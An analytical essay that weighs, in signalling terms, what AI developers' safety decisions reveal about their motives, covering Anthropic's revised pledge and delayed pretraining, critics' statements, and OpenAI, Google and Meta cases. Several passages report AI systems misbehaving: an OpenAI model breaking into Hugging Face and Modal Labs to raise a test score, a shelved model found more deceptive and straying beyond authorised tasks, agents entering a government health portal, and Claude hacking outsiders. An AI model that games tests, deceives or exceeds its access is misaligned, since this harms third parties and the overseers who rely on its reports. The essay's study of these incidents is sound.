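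According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, Anthropic promises in the new version of its pledge to disclose more about risks and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It also promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, described the change in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* as the removal of a core safety commitment.

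The old pledge was close to the rule of a commitment type, which acts the same way whatever its rivals do. A normal type would want to drop such a rule once following it seemed to hurt its interests. But a company that cared only about safety might also drop the rule if it thought stopping would let someone less careful take the lead. The change is therefore ambiguous evidence about motives.

Anthropic's policy no longer gives observers a reason to expect a pause while the company believes it is behind, although Amodei wrote in November that it would stop if it came to think that AI could not be built safely. A breach of the policy would also be harder to spot, because the company's own leaders judge whether both conditions for a delay are met.

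Anthropic changed the policy openly, which counts in its favour. A company that planned to break its pledge could have left it in place and kept getting credit for it until it had to pause. Announcing the change in advance fits a reputation for keeping one's word better than a reputation for always being cautious. Critics would reply that the pledge never had much value because the company could rewrite it before having to act on it.

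### Critics and costly decisions

A group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement* in response to Anthropic's public share offering in November 2026. Its signatories, who include the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that it uses "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". According to an analysis from Fudan University, outside observers had already connected the company's call for a slowdown with its plans to sell shares.

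These critics are describing pooling. A company that wanted only money and power would also talk about safety if the talk brought in capital and staff. This is a good reason to discount talk, but a weaker reason to discount decisions that cost the company more than they bring in. Amodei had listed some of those decisions in October, in a reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sets out both sides of that exchange. He agrees that the decisions on Amodei's list involved substantial sacrifices and does not think any of them was a nefarious scheme, but he thinks other considerations compelled several of them, sometimes in ways the public could not see. The table lists five of the decisions, each with a selfish reason a normal type might have had for it. These reasons are only possibilities, and nothing here shows that Anthropic acted on them.

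| Decision | Why a normal type might have made it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53, a California AI safety law | The law may burden rivals more than a company that already complies | Public positions, but not private lobbying |
| Strict filters on biological questions | An attack planned with its model could ruin the company | Which requests the model refuses |
| Delaying a model called Mythos | Misuse of the model could lead to lawsuits or a ban | The release date, and the model's abilities once it is out |
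| Not selling to companies based in China | Some of them may be competitors | Little, unless a refused customer speaks up |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | Goodwill around the time of a share offering | Company filings |

How much a developer's cautious decisions reveal about its type depends less on their number than on whether one motive could explain them all. Suppose an audience initially thinks there is a 2% chance that a company is always careful, and that a normal company would make each of five cautious decisions with probability 30%. If a normal company's reasons for the five were unrelated, seeing all five would raise the 2% to about 89%. But a normal company might make all five only because a reputation for safety is valuable to it. If there is a 30% chance that it has this motive, and it would make none of the decisions otherwise, seeing all five raises the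 2% only to about 6%.

The most informative decisions would therefore be those a developer wouldn't make just to protect a valuable safety brand. Amodei's list also includes a clash with the US Department of War, which could be an example, since few companies would antagonize so powerful a customer for the sake of their image. But some customers and employees may have admired the company for it.

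Four of the nine items on Calvin's list concern Anthropic's growth, including its own chip-design team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and the growing share of AI development that Claude leads. Amodei calls these ordinary business. He argues that a company at the frontier is much better able to raise the whole industry's standards, a strategy he calls a "race to the top". He may be right, but if a careful company has good reason to buy chips and build models as fast as a careless one, most of what it does won't help observers distinguish its motives from the careless company's.

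Calvin also criticizes the changes to the safety policy, which Amodei defends as necessary for flexibility, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Another complaint concerns Anthropic's letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. The company blamed a "misconfiguration" and wrote that misaligned goals were not the best explanation, but later retreated from the letter. Amodei accepts that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the bill better. An audience can probably learn more from the letter than from the chip team, because the letter shows how Anthropic described bad news when the description mattered.

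Lobbying is hard to judge because outsiders see only part of what a company tells legislators. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an essay by a critic, says that Anthropic worked to weaken strong safety bills in California and New York. Amodei says that the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. Both claims could be true, since they mostly concern different bills.

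A company can be sincere and still be unable to do what it promises, so motives are only part of the question. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks good to those who believe that care and excellent operations can solve the safety problem, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if those aren't enough. He complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts the first view more than he argues for it.

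### The delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous body of data. He said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment with human values and intentions. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he also said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects.

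How much the six-week delay reveals about the developer's type depends on how much the developer lost by it. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both can be right, since a delay can hurt a company's sales while its other research continues. Lifland (2026), writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants AI research paused as soon as possible.

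A normal type might have accepted this cost, because better security protects a company's most valuable asset from thieves and a safer model is easier to sell. The timing is weak evidence against the idea that Anthropic wanted to impress investors, because it had completed its $81 billion share offering 11 days earlier and an announcement before the sale would have been more useful. However, a listed company still cares about its share price, and legal limits on what companies say around an offering may have affected the timing.

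Outsiders cannot easily confirm that Anthropic paused pretraining. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic might simply have reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that faking such a public pause would be very risky because an employee would probably expose it.

A third reader doubted that Amodei would fake a pause now, because he would lose trust for little gain, but thought he might in the last few months before superintelligence. Because the stakes rise as superintelligence approaches, even a real pause in 2026 would be weak evidence of what the company would do in those last months.

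Some proposals would make restraint easier to verify. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the reports. In its example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for research into new capabilities and 4% for other research. If auditors had seen the share for capabilities research fall in November, outsiders could tell a real pause from a change of schedule. Amodei himself has called for outside evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access".

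The companies say they want rules for everyone. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed Amodei's call. Anthropic had earlier suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI down, and said that it would need a credible way to show that the leading companies had slowed. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the call was genuine and later signed the November statement. A normal type could sincerely support such rules, because a company loses much less by slowing down when its rivals have to slow down too. Support for them is therefore poor evidence that a company would hold back alone.

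The share offering could also change the company. New shareholders may press for faster growth, although Anthropic's unusual governance structure may limit their influence. Anthropic made every decision on Amodei's October list before they arrived. Unlike most changes of type in the models, this one is public, so the audience knows when to start giving the older record less weight.

### OpenAI's pause, shelved model and published incidents

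During a test of its cybersecurity skills, one of OpenAI's AI systems broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs, apparently to get a higher score. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach forced the company to pause its own model training in 2026. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports that the pause lasted two weeks and that OpenAI tightened its security.

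Almost any company, whatever its type, would have had reason to pause after that breach, if only to find out what had gone wrong. The victims could confirm the breach but not the pause. Anthropic's delay had no such trigger, which makes it harder to explain as damage control but also harder for outsiders to check. After some earlier temporary slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions.

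In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

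Businesses don't want an AI agent that deceives them, so a developer of the normal type might also have shelved this model to protect its sales. OpenAI would have given stronger evidence of commitment by holding back a model whose faults its customers would never have noticed. OpenAI ran the tests internally, and outsiders cannot run their own on an unreleased model. Shelving the model had a real cost, but a limited one, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

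OpenAI also publishes cases in which its agents misbehave. It had published 19 by mid-October, most of which dated from May or June, according to a Fortune article from that month, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. A company that reports its own failures risks looking worse than one that keeps quiet. If the audience judges developers only by the number of incidents they report, developers have less reason to disclose the information the audience needs.

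The list still shows only what OpenAI chose or had to include. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November) describes an agent that got into an Australian government health portal in June. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Whatever caused the delay, it made OpenAI's safety record look better than it was for about three months.

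OpenAI says it has since tightened its requirements for releasing models. If so, the incidents of May and June may be a poor guide to how it works now, and the shelved model is the more recent evidence. An outsider would need to see the old and new requirements, and how the company applied them, to know how much had changed.

Former employees could help outsiders judge a company's motives, because they know things that its conduct does not reveal. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues recount that Vox found contract terms that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company, and that OpenAI removed the terms after the publicity. The critic's essay on Anthropic makes a similar complaint about agreements there, citing former employees who say the terms were explicit, although a co-founder had described them as ambiguous. An audience that doesn't know whether former staff were free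 to speak should give less weight to their silence.

### Google and Meta

Publicity worked well in the case of Google's AI-written search answers. Google introduced these short answers in May 2024, and one of them suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues describe how a post about it went viral, newspapers picked up the story, and Google improved the feature.

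Any type of company would have fixed a fault that millions of people were laughing at. Anyone could see the mistake and test whether later answers were better. The episode is good evidence that Google corrects visible errors, but it has little bearing on risks that users cannot see. Google has also replaced the underlying models several times since then, so even the record on visible errors needs regular updating.

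Meta's score for securing model weights shows how hard less visible risks are to judge. Wang and colleagues gave Meta at least 60% overall but zero on the commitment to secure weights. At the time, Meta let people download the weights of its main models, so it had less to protect than a company that kept its weights secret. The score doesn't show whether releasing weights was itself careless, which is a separate dispute.
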